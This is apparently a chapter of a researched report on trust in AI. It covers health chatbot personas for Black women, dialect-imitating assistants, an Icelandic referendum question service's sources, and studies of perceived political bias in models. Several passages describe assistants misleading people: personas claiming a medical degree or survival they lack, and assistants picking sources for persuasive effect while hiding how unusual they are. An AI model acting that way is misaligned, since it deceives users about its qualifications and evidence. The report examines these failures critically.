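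*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a national survey that separated the effect of race from the effect of bad treatment. The survey covered 2,039 American adults in the summer of 2023, and about two-thirds had little trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly. Among people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care, the odds of trusting the system were 0.66 times the odds among everyone else, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 0.92. For example, if 35% of people without such an experience trusted the system, about 26% of those with one would. The difference was slightly larger for trust that the system would protect patients from harmful AI, where the odds were 0.57 times those among everyone else.

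After Nong and Platt adjusted for discrimination, general trust in the health system and other factors, being Black was not associated with lower trust. Black respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely than white respondents to expect protection from harmful AI. Black and white patients with similar experiences of care may therefore judge medical AI in much the same way. But a patient whom a hospital has treated badly will probably trust the whole health system less, so adjusting for general trust hides part of the effect of that treatment. The question was also about health systems, and people may feel differently about a chatbot they open themselves.

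### When distrust is reasonable

Several philosophers reject the view that this mistrust is a gap in patients' knowledge that better information could fill. Naomi Scheman argues that members of marginalised groups can have good grounds for distrusting scientists whose institutions treat those groups unjustly, even where the injustice has not made the findings false. She reasons that laypeople rely on an institution to have been careful on their behalf, and that how it treats people like them is some of the best evidence they have of whether it was. In *The Epistemic Role of Trust Between Scientists and Lay Publics*, an abstract for a conference session, she concludes that scientists and universities are responsible for making their institutions trustworthy in fact as well as in appearance.

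The philosopher Louise Antony asked in reply whether this was epistemology or politics. Doctors at an unjust hospital may still know the right dose, so a complaint about injustice is not a reason to think the dose is wrong. Scheman (2013), in *Reply to Louise Antony*, agrees that the problems are political. But the two are hard to separate in medicine. At Tuskegee the injustice consisted largely of lying to patients about their own treatment, which bears much more directly on whether to believe a doctor than unfair hiring in a university laboratory does.

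Maya Goldenberg makes a similar case about vaccines in *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021). She thinks public health officials have mistaken a breakdown of trust for ignorance or hostility to science, and so have kept supplying facts when they should have asked what they had done to lose people's confidence. Meena Krishnamurthy goes further and finds value in distrust itself. Her *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015) draws on Martin Luther King's disappointment with white moderates, who he came to believe would not act justly unless pressed. Such distrust led people to organise and protect themselves. Some health researchers similarly describe mistrust as a form of self-preservation, according to *Medical Mistrust* (Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio, 2025), a review of how researchers use the term.

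If the distrust is reasonable, the distrusted party should act first to repair the relationship. A hospital can change the facts that a patient is responding to, while she can only trust the hospital again, which leaves her exposed if nothing has changed.

Distrust can still harm the people who hold it. If Alsan and Wanamaker are even half right, some men who had every reason to avoid doctors died sooner because they did. *Skepticism the Virtue of Preemptive Distrust* applies the philosopher Lisa Tessman's term "burdened virtue" to distrust under oppression, meaning a trait that people need to survive but that doesn't necessarily help them flourish. In *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, Heidi Grasswick argues that when people lack grounds for trusting science, losing the use of scientific knowledge is itself an injustice. A person whose distrust is justified can still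 commit dismissal, one of the two errors, and miss screenings as a result.

Jason D'Cruz adds that distrust tends to sustain itself. A person who distrusts a doctor reads an ambiguous remark as a slight, stays away, and so never learns whether she was mistaken. D'Cruz recommends some scepticism about one's own feelings of trust and distrust. That is sound advice for doctors too, since 20.9% of the Black liver patients thought doctors did not take their group's complaints seriously, compared with 5.9% of white patients. In *Trust and Distrust*, he also distinguishes people who distrust, and feel fear or cynicism, from people who merely lack trust and are waiting to see. A pleasant first conversation might win over someone who is waiting to see but make someone who distrusts more suspicious.

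### A barbershop and a clinic

Two experiments show that reasonable mistrust need not keep people from good care. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers of 52 Black-owned barbershops in Los Angeles County. In half the shops, barbers encouraged the men to see a pharmacist, who prescribed drugs in the shop under an agreement with the men's doctors. In the other half, barbers encouraged the men to improve their habits and make a doctor's appointment.

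After six months, average systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by 27.0 points in the shops with pharmacists and by 9.3 points in the others. In the shops with pharmacists, 63.6% of customers reached a healthy level of below 130 over 80, compared with 11.7% in the others. These are very large effects for a trial of this kind.

Both groups in the trial, which people often cite as proof of what a trusted messenger can do, had such a messenger in the barbers who gave them health advice. Only one group was then also treated by a competent professional. The barbers may well have been necessary, since they got the men to sit down with a stranger, but their encouragement alone achieved much less.

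In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets in Oakland, California, and invited them to a free clinic. They randomly assigned a Black or non-Black male doctor to each of the 637 men who came. Each man saw a photograph of his doctor on a tablet and chose which preventive services he wanted, such as a blood pressure check or a diabetes test. He then met the doctor and could change his choices.

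Men chose about as many services whichever doctor's photograph they saw on the screen. After they met the doctor, those with a Black doctor were 47% more likely to agree to a diabetes test and 72% more likely to agree to a cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample. They were also more likely to raise other health problems. Alsan and her co-authors projected that more Black doctors could close 19% of the gap between Black and white men in deaths from heart disease, though that extrapolates far from a single visit. The clinic also had only 14 doctors, so it is hard to separate the effect of race from the manner of a few individuals.

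The extra tests were ones that doctors recommend, so the men who agreed to them were dismissing less good advice. The experiment could not show whether they would also have followed a Black doctor's bad advice. Even so, Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman (2020), in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, suggest that a more diverse medical profession may be the most promising way to improve minority patients' trust. Developers have a reason to doubt that a chatbot should have a Black persona, because the photograph of a Black doctor had no effect, and a picture is the part of a Black doctor that a chatbot can copy most easily.

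### Sesi and Dr. Ebony

In the University of Washington's health system, 61.5% of eligible Black women were up to date with breast screening, compared with 73.3% of white women. Telephoning each patient takes a lot of staff time, so researchers there designed a chatbot. *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming* (Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues, 2024) describes how they designed it with Bridgette Hempstead, who leads Cierra Sisters, a Seattle organisation for Black women with cancer.

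The team began with 21 interviews, most of which Hempstead conducted. The women described cost, fear of pain, bad experiences and mistrust. Of the 20 who gave an opinion of an early mock-up, 18 thought it would be useful for scheduling. The team then built a prototype with a persona called Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a language of southern Africa, and showed it to three focus groups with nine women in all.

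Participants disliked the name Sesi. One woman said other communities patronise Black Americans by assuming they know Africa, when they have never been there. Another looked at Sesi's picture and wondered whether "she" knew what she was talking about. Some participants worried about privacy. A woman in the second group said the chatbot did not speak to her as a Black woman, and asked, "Who made the app?"

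She had identified the check for benevolence that Sperber and colleagues describe, and no name could satisfy it. The women liked an image of a Black mammography technician, and one said that only Hempstead's involvement had made the thing feel personal. Hempstead was running the focus groups, so politeness may explain some of this. But Hempstead had led her organisation for more than 25 years, and the women could find out what she had done in that time, whereas Sesi had no history for them to check.

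The team then tested personas on a larger scale in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 each watched an animation of one of five chatbots. Four showed a picture of a Black woman named Ebony, who was presented as either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and used either direct or polite wording. The fifth gave the facts with no name or picture. Each woman rated how much she trusted the chatbot and how likely she would be to use it to book a mammogram.

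| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Likelihood of using it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

Overall, the five versions did not differ significantly on either question. The polite doctor narrowly beat the version without a persona on both, but with several comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The team had expected direct wording to do better because older Black adults in earlier interviews had thought it more factual, but the women barely noticed which wording they had.

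Participants' comments are more useful than the averages. Some were glad to see a Black woman, while others found the persona stereotyped. Sixteen objected to the name, 11 of them in the groups that saw "Dr. Ebony", and one suggested that Dr. Melissa or Dr. Joan would have worked just as well. A woman in an earlier focus group had proposed the name Ebony, and Hempstead had picked the picture. Consulting the community did not prevent these objections, since one participant cannot speak for all Black women over 40.

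Several women disliked the survivor persona for a better reason. They noticed that the chatbot made a false claim in its opening messages, when it said that a mammogram had saved its life. As one of them remarked, it was just a chatbot. The doctor persona had the same fault, since a scripted program has no medical degree, but it drew less criticism for it. If the polite doctor did gain some trust, it did so by claiming a qualification it lacked, and women would have kept trusting it even if someone had replaced its script with a worse one.

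Some women wanted the chatbot to explain why Black women die of breast cancer at higher rates, including the roles of poverty and the health system, because the statistic alone seemed to blame Black women for it. The chatbot could have given that explanation regardless of its name.

### Assistants that imitate a group's speech

A persona can also include the way an assistant talks. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested assistants that wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, or in slang common among LGBTQ+ Americans. They recruited 498 Black Americans who used the dialect and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used the slang, and expected both groups to rely more on an assistant that spoke as they did.

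Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One assistant offered help in standard English and the other in the group's own style. GPT-4 had written these short offers in advance, and people from each group had confirmed that they sounded right. Each offer expressed moderate confidence without revealing an answer. Participants then chose whether to use the assistant's response or answer alone, and the researchers counted how often they chose the assistant.

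Black participants relied slightly less on the assistant that used African American English (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it slightly less (by 0.19). They also found it more frustrating and clearly preferred the other assistant. LGBTQ+ participants felt more as if they were with someone when the assistant used slang, but they found it more frustrating, and their trust did not change. They also relied on it slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons leave out about a fifth of the participants, who had not recognised the style as their own.

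Some people enjoyed the imitation. One liked being called "diva", and a few Black participants said the assistant sounded like them. Others called it forced or mocking, and one disliked an AI using such language if the programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to have a claim to a dialect through family or experience, which a program lacks. They offer several reasons why the slang caused less offence, including that people usually learn it as adults, whereas many Black Americans grow up speaking African American English at home.

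Preferring standard English doesn't show better judgement, though. One participant who disliked the dialect said that the assistant using it seemed not to know proper English and that the other sounded intelligent, although neither had given an answer. Standard English is as superficial a cue as dialect, and an assistant that used it to sound authoritative would be exploiting a prejudice against the people it was talking to.

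The experiment did not vary how often the assistants were right, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust was warranted. But there is a general reason to think that imitated speech is no evidence of trustworthiness. When a Black doctor talks about growing up in Oakland, her speech is hard to fake and comes with relevant experience, such as having been a patient herself. A barber who sends customers to a bad pharmacist will lose them. A language model can easily produce the same words, and could do so just as well if its medical advice got worse. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, any trust the words gained would be unwarranted.

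Basoah and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models had trouble both interpreting and writing African American English. Some systems also give worse answers to some groups of users. A woman who describes a lump in her dialect needs an assistant that understands her. It can answer in plain standard English and use her dialect if she asks.

### What community control could add

If it matters who made the app, a developer can make it look as if Black women did, or give Black women some say over what it does. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of Black people who use AI writing tools, warns about the first approach. A tool that seems designed with its users in mind may gain their trust without making the company answerable to them on privacy or anything else.

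Cierra Sisters had real influence on the Washington project. Hempstead led the interviews and focus groups, joined the regular research meetings and helped interpret what the women said. Control would go further, letting a community organisation refuse a feature, see the chatbot's mistakes, decide who may keep the conversations, and shut the service down. A hospital that let Cierra Sisters switch off its chatbot would make itself vulnerable, as O'Neill's shop does by taking back socks.

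Such control could also help because most users never find out whether an answer was right. An organisation that reviewed a sample of conversations each month, with a doctor it chose, could find errors that no single patient would notice. If it published its findings, a woman who distrusted the hospital could rely on people she had better reason to believe, and her trust in the chatbot would fall if its answers got worse. This would not help someone who also distrusted the organisation, because she would still have to take its word.

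A community's control over a health chatbot should have limits. The community can say which questions matter and what risks its members will accept, but it cannot settle by vote whether mammograms save lives, and a board that shared a popular false belief might want the chatbot to repeat it. The community could reasonably insist that the chatbot explain the evidence and name the people behind it.

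Control also has to lead to care that people can use. One woman in the Washington interviews had raised screening with her doctor two or three appointments earlier and was still waiting for the referral. A chatbot that only explained why screening matters would leave her still waiting, but one that booked her mammogram would do roughly what the pharmacist did for the men in the barbershops.

A community partner with no power can make matters worse. The Black-run institutions at Tuskegee gave staff, premises and credibility to the syphilis study, but their involvement did not make the men in it any safer. Similarly, an organisation that endorses a hospital's chatbot but can't read its error records or shut it down would lend the hospital its reputation without being able to protect patients.

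## Choosing sources for a public question service before a referendum

On 29 August 2026, Iceland voted against resuming talks on joining the European Union, with 52.8% voting No (The Brussels Times, *Iceland votes against EU membership talks*, 2026). That spring, the University of Iceland was reviving Evrópuvefur, a website that answers the public's questions about the EU, and this time an AI model would draft the answers. The service has editorial independence, but the Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for the work and, according to EUalive's *Iceland rejects restarting EU talks in blow to Brussels* (2026), the prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, campaigned for Yes. A No voter therefore had an obvious reason to ask who chose the service's sources.

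Researchers at the university tested the service before it opened to the public. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared answers based on a collection of vetted articles with answers based on the open web. One of the four researchers works for the university unit that runs the service.

### How an assistant finds and cites documents

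A language model can answer from what it learned in training, but then it has no document to show the reader. Many assistants therefore fetch documents first, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In the curated version of Evrópuvefur, a program converts every article into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, picks the articles with the closest lists, and pastes them into the instructions for one of Google's Gemini models. The model then writes an answer and links its claims to those articles. It is instructed to say when the articles don't contain enough information.

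The collection held about 670 relevant articles, which experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU. Nobody had updated them since.

In the web version, the model writes its own search queries, chooses which pages to use and lists the ones it cites. Its instructions named dozens of trusted sites, such as those of EU bodies, Icelandic ministries and statistics offices. They also told it to avoid using blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites as evidence for facts.

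The search can miss the best document, the model can cite a page that doesn't support its claim, and a page can support the claim but be wrong. The list of references is also an incomplete record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes research that distinguishes the pages an assistant appears to have visited from those it cites. It also describes an audit in which Google Search, Google's AI summaries and Gemini drew on largely different sources, although Google runs all three.

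### Coverage against trustworthy sources

Einarsson and colleagues had an AI model write 287 questions based on the public debate, and the service answered each one twice, once from curated sources and once from the web. Five reviewers then checked 262 of the curated answers and 187 of the web answers. The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, from bachelor's to doctoral level, though the paper calls them domain experts. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could flag any source it cited.

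Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. Web answers cited about six sources each, so reviewers flagged only about 10% of citations. They flagged a source in 6% of the curated answers, but they could flag those articles only for being out of date, so this rate is not comparable with the 35% for web answers.

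The criteria that reviewers applied to both kinds of answer allow a fairer comparison.

| Share of reviewers' evaluations | Curated articles | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those that answered: factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those that answered: relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Of those that answered: publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

When the curated version didn't answer a question, 87% of the time its response was that its articles lacked the information. When it did answer, its answers were more often fit to publish, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

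The method of counting errors used earlier for Persons A, B and C also works here, with each unanswered question counting as one point. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, the curated version gives about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones and leaves 52 questions unanswered, while the web version's numbers are 78, 14 and 8. For someone who believes every answer, the web version is therefore better unless being misled is more than about five times as bad as getting no answer. This estimate is rough because the two versions answered different questions. A ratio above five is plausible, though, because a voter can look elsewhere if she gets no answer but may not know she needs to if she gets a wrong one.

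The service doesn't have to choose one version. Einarsson and colleagues kept the service's own articles off the web version's trusted list to test outside sources, and they suggest adding those articles. Updating the articles would also help.

The experts' flags are less reliable than they may seem. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to show how often they would agree. Of the 77 comments they left on web sources, 17 objected to a partisan outlet, 16 to an opinion piece and 15 to a second-hand report where an original was available. Those are good reasons, but one reviewer took a page's strange layout as a sure sign that it was unreliable. The 35% is the share of answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source, and other reviewers might have objected to more or fewer.

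### What a reader could not see

The quality of the writing was a poor guide to the quality of the sources. Reviewers judged 73% of the web answers with a flagged source to be well written in Icelandic, compared with 83% of the other web answers. Answers with flagged sources were also slightly more likely to go out of scope or invent facts. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they all point the same way, and the study may have been too small to confirm them. Even if they are real, they would hardly help a reader spot bad sources, since most answers with flagged sources were well written.

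A missing source is even harder to notice. The web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in its 287 answers. RÚV is the country's most widely used and most trusted news source, and 62% of people in a national survey considered it politically independent, more than for any other outlet. The service did cite Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, in 30 answers.

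The trusted list left out RÚV, and under "reputable news outlets" it included the Irish branch of the European Movement, which campaigns in favour of the EU. But the list had little influence on which sites were cited. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without it, 21% of citations went to listed sites with the list and 12% without it.

The model cited RÚV 50 times in each of these runs. The runs used the same model and questions as the original run, but took place a few days apart from it and recorded citations in a different format. So the model did not consistently omit RÚV, and one audit of an assistant's sources may not hold for the next version, or even the next week. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes similar instability in chatbots' answers in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

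Citing RÚV more often would not have reassured everyone. In June 2026, *Kranablaðamennska og blekkingin um varanlegar undanþágur í Evrópurétti*, published on ogmundur.is, accused the Icelandic media of uncritically reprinting what the Spanish and Icelandic foreign ministers had said about Iceland's possible entry into the EU. It was about whether a new member can get permanent exemptions from EU law. A voter who agreed with it might see a link to a mainstream outlet such as RÚV as further bias.

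### Whether citations support the claims

A trustworthy source helps only if it supports what the assistant attributes to it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A few of these claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers cannot check it by following the links.

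Broader audits give worse figures because they count more kinds of fault. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found significant problems in 45% of assistants' answers about news and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with assistants for audiences and want governments to regulate AI assistants. The audit dates from October 2025, and newer models have replaced those it tested.

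In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed without one. Forum AI judged those answers by its own standards for bias and good sources, which other people might not share. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, similarly distinguishes getting the facts right from failing on context and judgement.

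NPR's own test was more favourable to chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

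Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is a particular risk in Icelandic, which only about 370,000 people speak. Anyone wanting to influence a vote could publish pages for assistants to find, and a university's service might then cite them.

Few users would notice, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). For the rest, a citation mainly serves to name the source.

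### How distrustful readers respond to labels

*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that supports news publishers' belief that their names make AI answers believable, though publishers have an interest in that finding. Advanced Television reports that only 37% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted the news overall, so a newspaper's name may well put off some of the rest.

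In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), of the University of Notre Dame, tested headline labels on 1,000 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines, and their own likelihood of sharing each one, from 0 to 10. One group saw no label. A second saw ratings from Ground News, a company that classifies news by political leaning, and a third saw the same ratings reversed. The fourth saw a verdict from ChatGPT, such as "accurate" or "unverified".

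The Ground News label raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT's verdict close behind. But the label worked significantly less well for conservatives than for liberals and moderates, while ChatGPT's verdict raised ratings about evenly across all three groups. ChatGPT's verdict also had the largest effect on willingness to share. The paper's title overstates the result, because AI "outranked" the media rating on sharing but not on average perceived accuracy.

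The comparison was also uneven because ChatGPT told people whether a headline was accurate, while Ground News told them only about political leaning. The more direct label could be expected to have the more consistent effect. Hoq and colleagues also grouped people by politics, not by trust in institutions, and conservatives may have had reasons other than distrust of institutions to discount the rating.

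Conservatives and liberals responded similarly to ChatGPT, which suggests that an AI's verdict can reach people who reject a media rating. But participants' ratings followed the verdict, and Hoq and colleagues did not test whether people resisted it when it was wrong, so both groups may over-trust it equally. Even the reversed Ground News ratings seem to have raised perceived accuracy, which suggests that people respond partly to the mere presence of a label. Hoq and colleagues warn that people may defer too readily to AI.

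### Sources that speak against their own interest

A distrustful reader may believe a source that has something to lose by what it says. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care reforms spread a rumour that "death panels" of officials would decide which patients deserved care. MIT News explains that the plans actually included paying doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life options. In a July 2010 poll, after the reforms had become law, 33% of Americans still believed the rumour and another 22% were unsure.

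The political scientist Adam Berinsky ran two experiments in 2010 for *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015). He gave people a news story that contained a rumour about the health care law, either alone or with a correction, and varied the party of the person who corrected it. Both Republicans and Democrats were more willing to reject the rumour when a Republican debunked it. Republicans had opposed the law, so they had nothing to gain by defending it. In a later summary, Berinsky (2017) concludes that who debunks a rumour matters as much as how they do it.

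This response is reasonable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks the rumour is equally likely to be true or false. A Democrat who supports the law would deny the rumour 95% of the time if it were false and 90% of the time if it were true, so his denial should lower her estimate that it is true only from 50% to 49%. A Republican who opposes the law would deny it 30% of the time if it were false and 3% of the time if it were true, so his denial should lower her estimate from 50% to 9%.

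But this works only if nobody went looking for the denial. Suppose an assistant searches the statements of 50 such Republicans and quotes one who denied the rumour. Even if the rumour were true, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them would deny it, assuming each decides independently. A reader who sees only the quotation will lower her estimate that the rumour is true to 9%, but if she knew about the search, she should lower it only to 44%. The assistant will have misled her, even though the quotation is genuine. If she also learned that the other 49 had not denied the rumour, she should become almost certain that it was true, because a false rumour would have drawn about 15 denials.

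An honest assistant therefore chooses a source because it is competent and represents the evidence fairly, and treats it as a bonus if the source's interests run against what it says. It also tells the reader how typical the source's view is. An assistant is selecting for effect when it picks a source because the reader will like it and hides how unusual the source's view is. The assistant can test a choice by asking whether explaining it to the reader would make the source less convincing. "This senator opposed the law, and most of his colleagues who read the bill agree with him on this point" would pass, if it were true. An AI fact-checker restricted to one party's outlets would need to be equally open about that restriction.

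The assistant also has to identify the source's interest correctly, because a statement such as the CDC's changed page on autism can look like an admission against interest when it isn't one.

Berinsky also found that repeating a rumour made it more powerful, even alongside a strong correction. He attributes this to *fluency*, the tendency to believe claims that come easily to mind. In an earlier study he describes, people read a CDC flyer on myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they were more likely to mistake the myths for facts than the reverse. The danger may be smaller in a long, tailored conversation like those in Costello and colleagues' debunking experiments. Still, an assistant loses nothing by opening with what the law does and mentioning the rumour only once.

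### An answer for a suspicious voter

Suppose a No voter asks whether the government used Evrópuvefur's AI to push people towards Yes. An assistant could answer like this:

The pre-launch test doesn't show that the service's sources favoured Yes, but nobody measured whether its answers did. The evidence comes from Einarsson and colleagues at the University of Iceland, which runs the service, so they have an interest in its reputation. The foreign ministry paid for the study, though the researchers say it had no role in it, and the prime minister campaigned for Yes. The web version cited Útvarp Saga, which opposes EU membership, in 30 of 287 answers and RÚV in none. On average, the audiences of the Icelandic news outlets it cited were about as nationalist or internationalist as the whole population. But the students who checked the sources may have leaned towards the EU, as the researchers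 admit. Two outlets whose audiences lean nationalist received 27% of the citations to Icelandic news outlets and 47% of the students' flags. They may be worse sources, or the students may have disliked their politics. The paper prints all 77 of the students' comments on web sources, so readers can check whether they objected to poor evidence or to opinions. One student, for example, flagged an article because the pro-EU European Movement had published it.

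The researchers' admission about their reviewers goes against their own interest, and the assistant can cite it honestly because the assistant also gives the figures that point the other way. A better check would be to have Yes and No voters rate the flagged pages with the outlets' names removed. The full set of ratings is available only on request from the researchers, so to see it the voter would have to rely on the people she suspects. The university could remove that obstacle by publishing the ratings.

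## Balanced answers for people who think AI is politically biased

The No voter in Iceland suspected one service run by one university, but in the United States people suspect nearly every leading assistant, usually of leaning left. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," President Trump said in July 2025, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a different worry among Democrats, that technology companies are changing their policies to please his administration.

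Someone who thinks an assistant favors the other political party has a reason to dismiss its answers, even when they are correct. On some questions, the assistant can address this well by presenting both sides.

### Whether people see a slant

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested the charge of political bias by showing more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They measured *perceived slant*, meaning which party's views a reader thinks an answer favours.

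People saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-highest perceived left slant, although xAI promotes them as unbiased.

Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The Democrats' judgment is more convincing because they had no obvious motive to complain about answers that favoured their own side.

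An answer can be slanted without containing an error. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing it because people deserve a second chance, and left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. That answer is slanted because it takes a side on a question of values. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more, and that perceived bias fell most among Republicans.

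People can also misjudge an assistant's slant from the sources it cites. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including Truth Search, which belongs to Trump's social media company. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes.

### The White House order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids it to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the order gives no example of a dogma on the right.

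The White House budget office put the order into practice that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and omitted "such as DEI" when restating the second. The Pentagon issued its own buying guidance in October 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

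The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others also objected to a draft contract clause, and their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule. A developer may build in a partisan judgement if the user can readily see it, and a seller can comply by disclosing the model's specifications or its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. These documents could help a suspicious person, but under Vought's guidance the seller gives them to the agency that buys the model. The agency gets the results of the seller's bias tests only if it asks for more than the minimum.

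The order is unlikely to settle anyone's suspicions, because the government that defines neutrality is a party to the dispute. Meeting that definition may make a model more believable to a Republican and less believable to a Democrat, even if neither has seen its answers change.

### What a warning of bias does

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much such suspicions matter by raising them in randomly chosen participants. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue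 for the economists' view and not to make anything up.

Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and half of these also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans in this last group read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of him with Trump.

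Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read only about the training data, a 23% reduction in persuasion, and by 0.86 points among those who also read about Altman, a 28% reduction (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up their belief entirely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

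In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. The two had thought that people might stop listening to a source they considered biased, but an AI model's comparison of the transcripts did not show this group to be clearly more dismissive. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, doubt about the speaker made people check the content more closely. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally.

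That extra checking did not make people more accurate here. The model had the same instructions in every group, so the people who resisted it more heard arguments of much the same quality as everyone else. If the economists are right, the warning made people more dismissive. The warning might also protect people from a model that argues for falsehoods, but nobody in this experiment faced one.

The warnings about Altman were true, but each participant was told about only one of two donations, and the two suggested support for opposite parties. Someone who knew about both would have had little reason to associate him with either party, and neither donation is evidence about rent control.

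### Why admitting an aim may cost less

In the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the effect of a bias warning, which also gives people a reason to be suspicious.

Disclosing an aim is different from disclosing an allegiance, however. If a doctor tells her patient she wants him to stop smoking, he may still think she wants it for his sake. If he learns that a rival of his employer pays her, he has grounds to doubt whose side she is on. Costello and colleagues disclosed only an aim, and their instructions still called the AI neutral. The general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment fits this explanation, because it acknowledged the model's potential for error without linking the model to an opposing side.

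The results may also conflict less than they appear to. A 28% cut in the effect Costello and colleagues measured would be about 3 points, which their experiment was too small to detect reliably. A direct test would tell some people the AI's aim, some its alleged allegiance, and some both, before the same conversation.

An assistant has to worry about looking partisan, and a disclaimer won't remove that impression if its answers keep taking one side.

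### Maximum equal approval

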